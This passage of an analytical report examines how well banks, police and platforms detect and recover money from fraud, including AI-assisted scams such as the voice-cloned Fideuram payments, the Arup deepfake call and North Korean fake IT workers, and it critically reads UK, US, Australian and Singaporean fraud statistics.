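The team also tested anomaly flags in the strict sense, using a method that looked for unusual behaviour without learning from any confirmed cases. On the operator's data, it found only 6 per cent of the illicit accounts, compared with 39 per cent for the method trained on past cases. More than nine in ten of the accounts it flagged as unusual were not illicit. A bank cannot expect to catch a new form of AI-assisted fraud merely because it looks different, although a system trained on older schemes may detect part of it.

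The comparison between banks and the operator is more informative than the percentages, because the percentages depend on schemes the team designed and real offenders may behave differently. The simulation also left out business accounts, so it could not include a payment like the building firm's £23,000.

### Payments that had already passed the banks' checks

One British pilot used real payments instead of simulated ones. Pay.UK, which operates the country's main systems for bank transfers, gave past payment records to Visa, Synectics Solutions and Featurespace. Each company built its own model and compared the activity the model flagged as suspicious with known fraud.

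In *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations* (2024), the operator reported an average 40 per cent "uplift" in fraud detection at a false positive rate of "5:1", enough to detect £112 million of fraud in a year. The ratio probably means five false flags for every true one, so about 17 per cent of flags would be correct, but Pay.UK doesn't define it. Pay.UK also doesn't give the detection rate before the 40 per cent rise.

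Visa (2024) used its detection system to analyse 12 months of payments, covering more than half of Britain's annual transfers between accounts. It identified 54 per cent of the fraudulent transfers that the banks' own systems had missed. Visa has a commercial interest in this figure, because it announced in the same release that it was offering the system to all British banks.

Visa's product page describes the result as an improvement in detection of more than 54 per cent, which is a different measure. Suppose the banks catch 60 of every 100 frauds and Visa's system finds 54 per cent of the other 40, or about 22. The total rises to 82, an improvement of 36 per cent. If the banks catch only 25, the same system finds about 41 more, an improvement of 162 per cent. We would need to know what share of fraud the banks caught to convert one measure into the other, or to tell how far Visa outperformed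 the pilot's average.

Visa estimates that the system could save £330 million a year, which is 54 per cent of the £611.5 million that Britain lost in 2023 to APP fraud and unauthorised remote banking fraud combined. Visa therefore seems to have assumed that the system would find the same share of fraud by value as by number, and that flagging a fraud would always save all the money. A Visa case study describes the whole £330 million as APP losses, but those came to only £459.7 million, so the system would have to prevent 72 per cent of them.

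Even so, the pilot has an advantage over the other tests. Any APP frauds among these payments had already convinced the customer and passed the bank's checks, so Visa's 54 per cent comes close to measuring how well a second check works when the first has failed. The true figure is lower if unreported scams, which are missing from the records, are harder to detect than reported ones. The pilot also used past payments, so fraudsters had no chance to adapt to it.

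### Signals from phone networks and platforms

Scam Signal, a service developed by British banks and mobile networks, sends banks live network data that may indicate a scam. Better voice clones should not directly weaken it or other flags raised after someone has been fooled.

Vodafone led the early development of Scam Signal. Its three-month pilot improved scam detection by 30 per cent at one major bank, according to *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud*, published by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. By the end of 2025 the service covered three of the four main British networks and 85 per cent of mobile users. The GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025) reports improvements in detection of "up to 40%" and a false positive rate of 3:1. Both figures come from FICO, whose fraud software uses the service, and the gain varied with the type of use. If the ratio means three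 false flags for each true one, a quarter of the flags were correct.

The service can help most with scams that begin by phone or text message. These made up 16 per cent of British APP cases in 2024 but 36 per cent of the losses, so a modest rise in detection could save a disproportionate amount of money.

Banks can also pass information to platforms. UK Finance worked with an unnamed major platform to test whether shared intelligence would improve the screening of adverts. The platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts, which suggests that its own screening had missed some that outside information could reveal. UK Finance doesn't give the starting detection rate, so the rise could be from 10 to 13 per cent of fraudulent adverts or from 60 to 78 per cent. It also doesn't say how many honest adverts the platform wrongly flagged.

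A separate pilot let NatWest and Metro Bank send information about scams to Meta. According to Which?'s *Meta and UK banks share data to combat scams*, 185 web addresses from banks helped Meta remove about 20,000 scam accounts, an average of more than 100 per address. A bank's report of one fraudulent site can evidently help Meta find a whole network of accounts. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many scam accounts remained.

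These results also depend on companies sending the data. Stop Scams UK, a group of banks, technology firms and phone companies, ran a data-sharing pilot in 2023. Its chief executive later called the amount of information shared "negligible", according to PYMNTS's *UK Banks Agree to Improve Data-Sharing in Anti-Fraud Battle*.

### From a flag to a stopped payment

None of the payment tests above measured whether a warning, a delay or a phone call changed a deceived customer's mind after a flag, so their detection rates are upper limits on what the flags would prevent. If an intervention persuades only one flagged customer in five, as in the earlier example, Visa's 54 per cent detection rate would mean about 11 per cent of scams stopped, and its £330 million would fall to £66 million. Persuading two in five would double both figures with the same software.

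*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) presents a system that learns from large numbers of victims' reports and then tries to recognise the type of scam while a customer is still talking to customer service. A customer who says that a supplier has changed banks and confirmed the change by phone gives the bank evidence that the payment record lacks, even while insisting that everything is in order. Recognising the type of scam is difficult because customers describe the same scam in very different ways and often leave out the important part.

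### How little the tests reveal about AI-assisted scams

None of these tests gives a separate detection rate for scams that used AI. The results probably apply best to such scams when the detector relies on movements of money. They are a less reliable guide for account applications, because the fraudster supplies much of the information and AI can help invent it. The Bank Account Fraud dataset dates from 2022 or earlier, so it predates today's tools for inventing that information.

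Measuring the difference would require labelled cases, which are scarce. Victims named AI as a factor in 956 British fraud reports in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, according to City of London Police. A bank whose customers made a tenth of those reports would have about 96 cases. If its system had flagged 60 per cent of them, the margin of error would be roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the bank could notice a large drop in detection but not a modest one.

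Those cases would also be a skewed sample, because a victim who never realised that the voice was fake cannot report it. The basic fraud categories are also becoming less reliable. Banks surveyed for Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) said that newer scams are making it harder to separate authorised from unauthorised fraud, because it is often unclear when the victim lost control of the account. Two banks could therefore classify the same scam differently and report different detection rates for APP fraud, even if they used identical software.

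## What fraud and reporting statistics show

Most of the tests above measured only whether a system flagged the deception. National fraud statistics also reflect what happened next, including warnings customers ignored and holds that came too late. But they mainly count frauds that succeeded and that somebody reported.

### Where the 70p figure comes from

British banks claim to stop 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud. The figure is the £1.68 billion that UK Finance members stopped in 2025 as a share of that amount plus the £703.4 million they lost. The same calculation gives 67 per cent for 2024.

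This rate can rise without banks stopping more money. In remote banking fraud, where an intruder gets into a customer's account online or by phone, banks stopped £240.2 million, down from £265.4 million. Losses fell faster, from £143.5 million to £104.4 million, so the prevention rate rose from 65 to 70 per cent. Repeated attempts may also inflate the rate. If a fraudster tries a stolen card in five shops and the bank refuses it each time, the bank could count five prevented frauds, although only one card was at risk.

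The average loss per case of card fraud is better evidence of progress. It fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, so fraudsters now have to misuse many more cards to steal the same amount. UK Finance credits the passcodes that banks send to customers, but flags that block a card after the first few purchases would also reduce the average loss.

UK Finance doesn't report how many honest payments banks blocked to achieve these results. Fraud affected only about one in 2,500 British payments in 2025 (Delesalle and Davey, 2026, *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*), so even with a low false positive rate, banks could have blocked more honest payments than fraudulent ones.

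### Why authorised fraud has no such figure

When a bank blocks a suspicious card payment, it can ask the cardholder whether they made it. In APP fraud, the customer did make the payment and may insist it is genuine. If the customer abandons the payment after a warning, the bank can't tell whether it prevented a scam or deterred a legitimate payment. UK Finance counts a case only when someone has lost money, so its APP figures would not include scams that warnings prevented.

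To calculate a prevention rate, banks would have to contact customers some months after stopping their payments and find out which payments were scams. They would also need to check that the customers had not paid the same fraudsters from another bank. They would then have to estimate how much money each intervention saved. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average, so stopping the second might also prevent the next seven or eight, or it might save nothing if the fraudster regains the victim's trust.

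Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, has come closest to measuring this. Its *Anti-scam practices of banks outside the four major banks* (2024) covers A$232 million of scam payments that customers made in 2022–23. The banks detected and stopped 19 per cent of them by value, though results varied significantly between banks (ASIC, 2024). They also recovered about 20 per cent of the payments that reached scam accounts, according to FST Media's *‘Nascent & immature’: ASIC takes non-major banks to task on scam response* (2024).

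Australia's four largest banks did no better, stopping about 13 per cent of scam payments according to ASIC's *Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023). That figure excludes some attempts that never got as far as a payment, so the full prevention rate was higher. The results are Australian and several years old, but they suggest that a British rate for APP fraud would be well below 70 per cent.

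### Which scams shrank and which grew

Banks recorded 248,070 cases of APP fraud in 2025. Total losses rose, but losses from some types of APP fraud fell. The table uses UK Finance's figures, and I calculated the payments per case from its totals.

| Type of scam | Losses 2020 | Losses 2024 | Losses 2025 | Payments per case 2020 | Payments per case 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | £68.8m | £43.1m | £41.3m | 1.3 | 1.6 |
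| CEO (a fake boss) | £4.8m | £11.9m | £5.6m | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Fake police or bank staff | £90.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £37.2m | £36.9m | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Investment | £109.4m | £158.1m | £221.5m | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Romance | £17.8m | £31.8m | £39.2m | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £35.3m | £58.4m | 1.7 | 3.5 |
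| All APP fraud | £420.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The first four types are malicious redirection, and their share of losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. UK Finance calls the latest falls record lows, but its comparable figures begin only in 2020, and CEO scams cost less that year than in 2025. The other four types, all malicious payee fraud, reached record highs.

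Payee-name checks fit this pattern well, because they work only against redirection. But they can't be the whole explanation, because losses from the first four types fell by between 1 and 53 per cent in 2025, and invoice losses on personal accounts rose by 24 per cent. The 53 per cent fall, in CEO scams, is based on only 197 cases. A single loss as large as Arup's $25 million would have been several times the year's total for CEO scams.

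Losses from similar scams rose elsewhere. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts American losses from business email compromise, which largely overlaps with invoice and CEO scams, at $3.05 billion, up 10 per cent. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that such losses almost tripled, to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. In Australia, payment redirection losses rose 9 per cent to A$166.8 million in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). Offenders evidently still use these scams, so British measures probably contributed to the falls in Britain.

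UK Finance thinks customer awareness likely explains the fall in scams by fake police and bank staff. The share of APP losses from scams that began by phone or text fell from 45 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025. This is consistent with greater awareness, but also with phone networks blocking more calls or offenders moving online.

The evidence that banks' flags improved is mixed. BioCatch, a fraud detection company, reports that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025, while UK Finance's confirmed APP cases rose by only 7 per cent. At face value, these figures mean that the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. But BioCatch can count only the attempts it knows about, so better detection would also raise its count.

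The average number of payments per case, however, rose from 1.6 to 2.1, when it should have fallen if banks were interrupting scams sooner. It rose within most types of scam, so the growth of romance and investment scams doesn't explain all of the increase. Victims may be paying in smaller instalments, but each instalment gave a bank another chance to stop the scam.

Offenders have probably also changed their methods. APP losses through international payments rose 40 per cent to £69.6 million, and money sent straight abroad never reaches a British receiving bank that could freeze it. Delesalle and Davey describe fraud that rose at one bank for a time and then seemed to move to another, though they warn that late reporting could produce the same pattern.

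The most plausible explanation is that British controls made redirection harder and offenders turned to scams in which the victim trusts the payee. The 2025 figures are weaker evidence of how well banks handle those scams today, because UK Finance records an investment or romance scam when the bank confirms it, sometimes years after the first payment. Some of the record losses therefore reflect flags that failed in earlier years.

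### Talking to victims before they pay again

Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police if they suspect fraud, which means a second person can check a payment as the customer makes it. Staff can notice things that a payment record doesn't contain, such as roofers waiting outside in a van.

UK Finance estimates that the scheme kept £58.8 million from fraudsters in 2025, or about £4,900 for each call. APP victims lost £35.8 million through branches that year. If all of the £58.8 million would otherwise have been lost in the same way, branches stopped about 62 per cent of the money at risk. That is a generous estimate, because the scheme also covers other kinds of payment and some customers might have changed their minds anyway. Still, it suggests that a conversation in person can work where an on-screen warning fails.

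Few victims now have that conversation. Branches accounted for only 6 per cent of APP losses in 2025, while losses through mobile banking rose 28 per cent to £301.8 million, more than half of the total. The average fraudulent payment was about £6,800 in a branch and £735 through mobile banking. Banks and police can't intervene in the same way for every suspicious mobile payment.

In Operation Level Up, FBI agents identify people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and contact them. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams that year.

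Singapore has used automation to speed up this kind of work. In a two-month operation, police and five banks disrupted over 600 scam attempts and averted more than S$38 million in losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026).

These schemes support the theory that flagging a scam late is still useful when the victim would have kept paying. The amounts saved are much less certain, because the organisations had to guess what each victim would have paid next, and none of the figures comes from a comparison with similar victims who were not contacted.

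### How much stolen money gets frozen

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 per cent.

The team dealt with only a small share of all reported crime. Victims filed 1,008,597 complaints and reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent from 2024. The team handled 0.4 per cent of the complaints, and the frozen money equalled 3.3 per cent of the losses. Its cases were unusually large, averaging about $298,000 compared with $20,699 for all complaints.

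The team needs details of the receiving account and some money left to freeze. Many victims notice the fraud too late or have paid in another way. More than half of all reported losses came from complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, which a bank can't freeze once the victim has sent it to a fraudster's wallet.

A freeze rate depends heavily on which cases go into it. Suppose there are 1,000 thefts of equal size. Victims report 100 of them within hours, when 60 per cent of the money can still be frozen, and 900 after several weeks, when only 2 per cent can. A team that pursues only the early cases has a freeze rate of 60 per cent. If it pursues all 1,000, the rate drops to 7.8 per cent, although the team freezes 30 per cent more money.

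The share of money frozen also varies with where it was sent. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports a rate of 61 per cent for transfers to American accounts, and the remaining figures imply about 52 per cent for international cases. The document calls the 61 per cent a "recovery rate", but victims may not have got the frozen money back.

Freezing one account can also protect a later victim. In March 2025 a senior citizen in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account while buying a property, and the FBI team had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer because it already knew about the account from the confirmed fraud, not because it had detected an anomaly, and the sending bank recalled the money. The FBI's freeze rate doesn't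 measure this benefit.

Singapore's figures cover a much larger share of losses. Police there reported S$97.7 million as "recovered" in the first half of 2026, equal to 24 per cent of the S$410.6 million victims lost. According to a footnote, this money is frozen, not returned.

A year earlier, police had frozen S$56.7 million in six months, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). The improvement may partly reflect a change in the types of scam. Cryptocurrency losses fell by 43 per cent, while business email compromise, which usually leaves money in a bank account, grew.

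Suspicious activity reports are harder still to interpret. Their number shows how often banks were suspicious, and one theft can lead to several reports as the money moves between banks. Banks that fear large fines may also file reports on harmless payments, as in the crying-wolf model. Judging the reports' value would require knowing how many of them investigators read, and how many of those led to a freeze or a conviction.

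### What the totals leave out

All these figures exclude unreported fraud, but a trial in Singapore gives some idea of how much there is. Police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

Late information can also change a trend. The Singapore Police Force initially put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million but has since revised the figure to S$500.2 million. Its headline fall of 17.9 per cent is based on the initial count for the first half of 2026 and the revised count for 2025. Using the initial counts for both years, losses fell by only 10 per cent.

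Total losses in Australia rose 7.8 per cent to A$2.18 billion in 2025. Losses to investment scams fell 11 per cent, the opposite of the British trend, but losses outside the five largest categories rose by half and now make up 40 per cent of the total. Some investment scams may have been counted in those other categories, so the fall may partly reflect how losses were classified.

The National Anti-Scam Centre combines five sources and subtracts A$438 million for scams that victims reported more than once. It warns against comparing the banks' figures for 2024 and 2025, because their data exchange no longer identifies which banks are included. It also corrected an error from the previous year, when a spreadsheet ran out of rows and left out about 27,000 reports with losses. Losses reported to the centre's Scamwatch service were 17 per cent lower in early 2026 than a year before, according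 to its *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026).

UK Finance's numbers come from banks that want technology companies to share the cost of fraud. Two-thirds of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases begin online, but they account for only 32 per cent of losses. Another 24 per cent of losses are of unknown origin, up from 4 per cent in 2022. These shares come from a subset of cases. If they applied to all APP fraud, losses that began online would have risen only from about £175 million to £184 million in three years, while losses of unknown origin would have risen from about £19 million to £138 million. The figures can't show that online platforms caused most of the recent growth in losses.

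AI use is the most poorly recorded of all. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. It counts any complaint that mentions AI. The total would therefore include a fake investment in an AI company even if the fraudster used no AI, and miss a cloned voice that the victim took for real. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

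Only 135 of the 24,768 American complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, although a cloned voice would be especially useful in this type of fraud. British banks' statistics divide authorised push payment (APP) fraud into eight types, none of which shows whether AI was used.

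## Case reports: cloned voices, deepfake calls and fake job applicants

National statistics rarely show whether a fraud involved AI or who noticed it first. Reports on individual cases sometimes show both, and how far the money had moved by then.

### Eleven transfers from Fideuram

In February 2026 fraudsters tricked Paolo Molesini, the chairman of Fideuram, into having about €95 million sent abroad. Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud seven months later, and most other reports repeat its account or rely on unnamed sources. The most detailed version, *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), retells a Milan court's seizure decree. The article reads like a machine translation from Italian, so it is much weaker evidence than the decree itself, but its amounts are precise and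 consistent with one another.

On 23 February Molesini received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The number was not the one Molesini had for Messina, but the tone was familiar. The sender wanted Fideuram to make payments for the urgent and secret purchase of a foreign bank. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the sender also claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly.

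Someone posing as Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer Molesini knew, then telephoned. *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the fraudsters had used AI to copy Nastasi's voice. The impostor also asked for a signed confidentiality agreement and sent eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

Molesini could not send the money alone. The request went to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, who, according to Williams, had already received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief executive. The message told him to expect an urgent and confidential request from the chairman, so when the request came, it seemed to confirm the message. Fideuram had two people checking the payment, but the fraudsters had prepared both of them, so the second check added little protection.

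It is hard to tell how much the cloned voice contributed. Molesini also had the messages, the documents and a plausible story, and a good human impersonator might have been enough. But the voice gave him a reason to trust the caller that the documents could not, because he knew the real lawyer and thought he recognised him.

Williams gives the following sequence of payments. The amount for 24 February is the total of €95.18 million minus the amounts for the other two days.

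| Date | Number of transfers | Destination | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | A Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI | €4.98m |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | €47.6m |
| 25 February | 4 | One company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.6m |

Fideuram was both the victim and the sending bank. In the building firm's invoice scam, the firm's bank could question the bookkeeper. At Fideuram, the people who would normally answer such questions had ordered the payments themselves. The size of the sum was also little warning, because Il Post describes a total near €100 million as normal for this kind of deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

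### Who noticed first

Reports differ on where the alarm came from. According to Reuters, Fideuram itself soon noticed something wrong with the payments and warned banks and officials in several countries. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), which retells Corriere's story, credits the bank's internal controls. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) says only that the alarm came soon after the transfers.

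In Williams's account, BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's internal checks then uncovered the fraud. This could be compatible with the other versions, because someone at Fideuram could truthfully say that internal controls had found the problem even if a Portuguese bank's warning had prompted the checks.

BPI therefore seems more likely to have raised the first flag, because the account that names it also gives a date and an order of events. But that account is a single second-hand article, and settling the question would require the decree itself. Which bank noticed first matters for judging later monitoring. If it was BPI, the receiving bank caught a deception that had got past two senior bankers and the sending bank's systems. If Fideuram noticed first, its own controls worked, but only after most or all of the money had left.

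The flag was not early in either version. The first €4.98 million reached Portugal on 23 February, so BPI took about two days to contact Fideuram. It may have raised an internal alert sooner and spent part of that time investigating, in which case the delay was due more to staffing than to detection.

### What came back

All of the money sent to Hong Kong came back, according to Williams, and another €13.1 million remained blocked at BPI. That leaves about €39.5 million missing. The recovery rates for the two destinations were therefore very different:

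- Hong Kong: €42.6 million of €42.6 million, or 100 per cent
- Portugal: €13.1 million of €52.6 million, or 25 per cent

This is what one would expect if the outcome depends on whether someone flags the payment before the fraudsters move the money. The Hong Kong payments went out on the day of the alarm, while the fraudsters had one or two days before the alarm to move the Portuguese money. The difference could also come from how quickly the banks responded or how quickly the fraudsters emptied each account.

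The whole net loss came from the first seven transfers. An alarm at the end of 24 February would have prevented the Hong Kong payments, but Fideuram got that money back anyway, so the alarm's main benefit would have been an earlier start on tracing the money in Portugal. An alarm after the first transfer would have kept €90.2 million from leaving.

Newspapers give different totals for the money recovered. The discrepancies are large enough to change the result by several percentage points.

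| Account | Returned or frozen | Still missing | Share returned or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | About €53m | About €36m | 56% |
| Williams, retelling the decree | €55.7m | About €39.5m | 58% |
| il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) | €59m | €36m | 62% |

About €6 million of the €95 million in the first row is unexplained. Rounding may be one reason, since Sky TG24 reports "over" €40 million blocked in China and €13 million in Portugal, which add up to €53 million. The €59 million may be €95 million minus €36 million. Neither possibility explains why the missing sum is €36 million in some reports and €39.5 million in another, although investigators could have found more money after the decree.

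These totals also include both returned and frozen money. A Chinese bank sent back the Hong Kong money, but the Portuguese money was still under court seizure in May. The recovery rate was about 45 per cent if we count only what Fideuram had definitely received.

The fraudsters converted the missing money into cryptocurrency, but investigators traced at least $4,260 of it to an online casino account in the name of a 48-year-old Israeli citizen, according to Williams. They have not established whether he controlled the account, and Sky TG24 notes that the name might be fictitious. A trace found this late may help a prosecution, but $4,260 is about one ten-thousandth of the missing money.

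### Two more Italian banks

Within a day of Corriere's story, il Giornale reported two further investigations by Milan prosecutors. In one, a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million in payments in May 2026. The money passed between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and authorities recovered part of it in Barcelona. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Prosecutors have not linked the three cases.

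il Giornale says that cloned voices were central to both. Businessonline.it's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026) is more cautious about the larger case. It describes emails from an address that seemed to belong to a colleague, and points out that not every source attributes a cloned voice to every fraud. The larger case is therefore good evidence that a manager trusted a false colleague, but poor evidence about AI.

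Both investigations began with complaints from the banks, so the banks eventually learned of the fraud. It is unclear whether an anomaly flag, a suspicious colleague or a call from abroad alerted them. Without the date of discovery, it is also hard to tell from the partial recoveries how quickly they found out.

Italian banks' general experience suggests that their own systems often aren't the first to notice fraud against companies. CERT Finanziario Italiano, the Italian financial sector's cybersecurity response team, collected figures on where fraud alerts came from, apparently for 2023. Internal transaction monitoring was the largest source, accounting for 53 per cent of alerts for retail customers and 37 per cent for corporate ones. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as customers or other banks. The figures cover only frauds that somebody noticed, so they are not detection rates.

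An earlier Italian case ended better for the victim. In 2025 fraudsters used AI to imitate the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, supposedly to free hostages. According to il Giornale, prosecutors returned almost all of it. Again, the public accounts focus on the voice and give little detail about how anyone found the money.

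### Arup and the Singapore call

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction. The message made the employee suspicious, Il Post reports, but then a video call faked by the fraudsters seemed to show the chief financial officer confirming the transaction. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five accounts in Hong Kong.

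The fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee asked head office about the transaction. No bank is publicly known to have flagged it, but that does not prove that every bank's system missed it. A sending bank could have questioned a payment and received a sincere assurance that it was genuine, and neither the bank nor Arup would have had much reason to publicise the exchange.

The payments averaged about HK$13 million each, which may not have looked strange for an international engineering firm. The five receiving accounts probably offered better evidence of fraud, especially if their holders had never dealt with Arup or if the money left quickly, but those details are not public. No recovery has been made public either, and a week would have given the fraudsters plenty of time to move the money.

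If the employee had asked head office after the first transfer, about HK$187 million would still have been in Arup's account, assuming the payments were of equal size. Asking head office was the same human check that had failed on the video call, but this time the question went to the real company.

A similar fraud in Singapore was caught much sooner. In March 2025 fraudsters impersonated the chief financial officer of a multinational company on WhatsApp and invited its finance director to a video call, where deepfakes of senior executives appeared. The director sent US$499,000 but became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong worked together to recover the full US$499,000 within days, according to the Singapore Police Force.

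As far as is known, the victim was therefore the first to suspect fraud. The bank and the police mattered afterwards because they could act on that suspicion across a border while the money was still there. If the fraudsters had stopped after the first payment, the director might have taken as long as Arup's employee to find out.

These cases suggest that speed matters, but they are too different to show how much. The Singapore theft was about a fiftieth the size of the Arup theft and involved only one payment, so police could concentrate on a single sum, whereas Arup's money had gone to five accounts.

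### North Korean workers with stolen identities

In a job scam, the human check is the interview, and an applicant who passes it often goes on to do months of ordinary work. North Korea's government uses stolen or invented identities to place IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, and takes much of their pay. Many of these workers live in China or Russia. An accomplice in the United States may receive the work laptop and keep it running at home so that the employee seems to be there. Investigators call a house full of such computers a laptop farm.

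AI can help fake job applicants alter a photograph, write a CV and answer questions during an interview. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, described hiring a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. The applicant had used an American's stolen identity and an AI-altered stock photograph. KnowBe4 held four video interviews and ran a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person.

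Security software detected an attempt to load malware almost as soon as the laptop was in use. KnowBe4's security team asked the new employee what was happening, and he said he was fixing a problem with his internet connection. The team was not convinced and cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

The security team could check the explanation against the laptop's activity, whereas a bank employee can only ask a deceived customer whether a payment is genuine. The worker's behaviour was also unusually conspicuous, and someone who only wanted a salary might have done nothing the software would recognise as an attack.

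In October 2024, the security company Secureworks described an employer that had hired a contractor who stole company data soon after starting work. The employer dismissed the contractor about four months later for poor performance, and only then received a ransom demand. Seeing the contractor's work had given the employer a second check on the applicant's claims, but it noticed only the poor performance, not the theft or the false identity.

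### What shared addresses and accounts reveal

A single employer may see only a new recruit with an ordinary home address, but the fraud is much easier to spot when someone can link that address to recruits at other companies. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona that helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies between 2020 and 2023. Investigators found more than 90 laptops at her home, and a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

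The 309 companies were in much the same position as banks that each hold one account in a chain of money mules. An employer that discovered a false identity could dismiss the worker but would not necessarily find the other workers at the same address. Delivery companies, payroll firms and internet providers could each see some of the connections but had no particular reason to look for them.

Sharing information can also help before anyone is hired, because interviewers then know what to look for. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported in 2025 that an applicant's email address matched one on a list from other companies in the industry. Its security team let the application continue to learn more, then asked questions about identity and location that the applicant struggled to answer.

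Payments leave similar connections. In its 2022 guidance on these workers, the American government told payment companies to look for accounts with logins from several places in a short time and frequent transfers to Chinese bank accounts. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts. The announcement does not show whether investigators found the accounts because a bank had flagged unusual activity.

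American law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, so a report could start an investigation without ever appearing in the published case. If a court announcement doesn't mention that a bank flagged the payments, that is therefore weak evidence that the bank missed them.

Tax records can also expose the scheme, though usually late. The worker's wages appear under the name of the person whose identity was stolen, and that person may then receive a tax demand for a job they never had. By then, the worker may have been employed for a year or more.

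### How long the workers stayed employed

Prosecutors usually publish how long the whole scheme ran, which can be much longer than any one job. Wages give a rough idea of how long each job lasted. Chapman's operation generated $17.1 million from 309 companies, or about $55,000 per company, which is six months' pay at an assumed salary of $110,000.

Another scheme, which the Justice Department described in June 2025, involved more than 100 companies and at least $5 million in revenue. That is roughly $50,000 per company, or five and a half months' pay at the same assumed salary. In a third case, prosecutors said that ten companies had paid at least $866,255 between them, or about $87,000 each, which is more than nine months' pay.

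These are averages, so some workers may have stayed several years and others only days. Many may have left voluntarily or lost their jobs for ordinary reasons. The figures still suggest that catching a fake worker on the first day, as KnowBe4 did, was far from typical of the companies in these prosecutions.

When the Justice Department announced five more guilty pleas in November 2025, most of the people it had convicted were accomplices in the United States or people it could extradite. The workers generally remained abroad, so a prosecution can close a laptop farm and still leave its former users free to apply for other jobs.

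Wages also have no simple recovery rate, because the employer usually received some work in return, and its main losses may be stolen data or the cost of investigating what the worker had accessed. In June 2025 the Justice Department asked a court to let it keep $7.74 million in cryptocurrency and other digital assets that it linked to these workers. Even if the court agreed, that money would not necessarily go to the employers.

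### What AI companies found

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes North Korean workers who used the company's model, Claude, to create professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once an American company had hired them. Some appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude's help. Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified.

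AI help that continues on the job is a more serious problem for later checks than AI help in the interview alone. The Secureworks employer dismissed its contractor for poor performance, but a worker with a capable AI model may perform well enough to avoid that. Models have also improved considerably since Anthropic's report and can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so poor work has probably become a less reliable sign of a false applicant.

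AI can also make it less effective to question someone about a suspicious alert. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that accounts resembling North Korean job schemes had used its models to invent explanations for avoiding video calls, working irregular hours and logging in from unauthorised countries. An employer that relies on the worker to explain an alert has much the same problem as a bank that calls a deceived customer, except that the worker is lying deliberately.

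Other signs, such as ninety laptops in one house or several supposedly unrelated employees sharing a payment account, depend less on how well the worker writes or codes. These signs are useful only if a company can compare information across several employees or employers.

AI companies can see a different part of the scheme. A single account may show someone asking for help inventing a work history, then answering interview questions, and finally writing code for an employer. But much of this activity also looks like ordinary job hunting and office work. The reports don't include how many similar accounts the companies missed or how long the ones they caught had been active.

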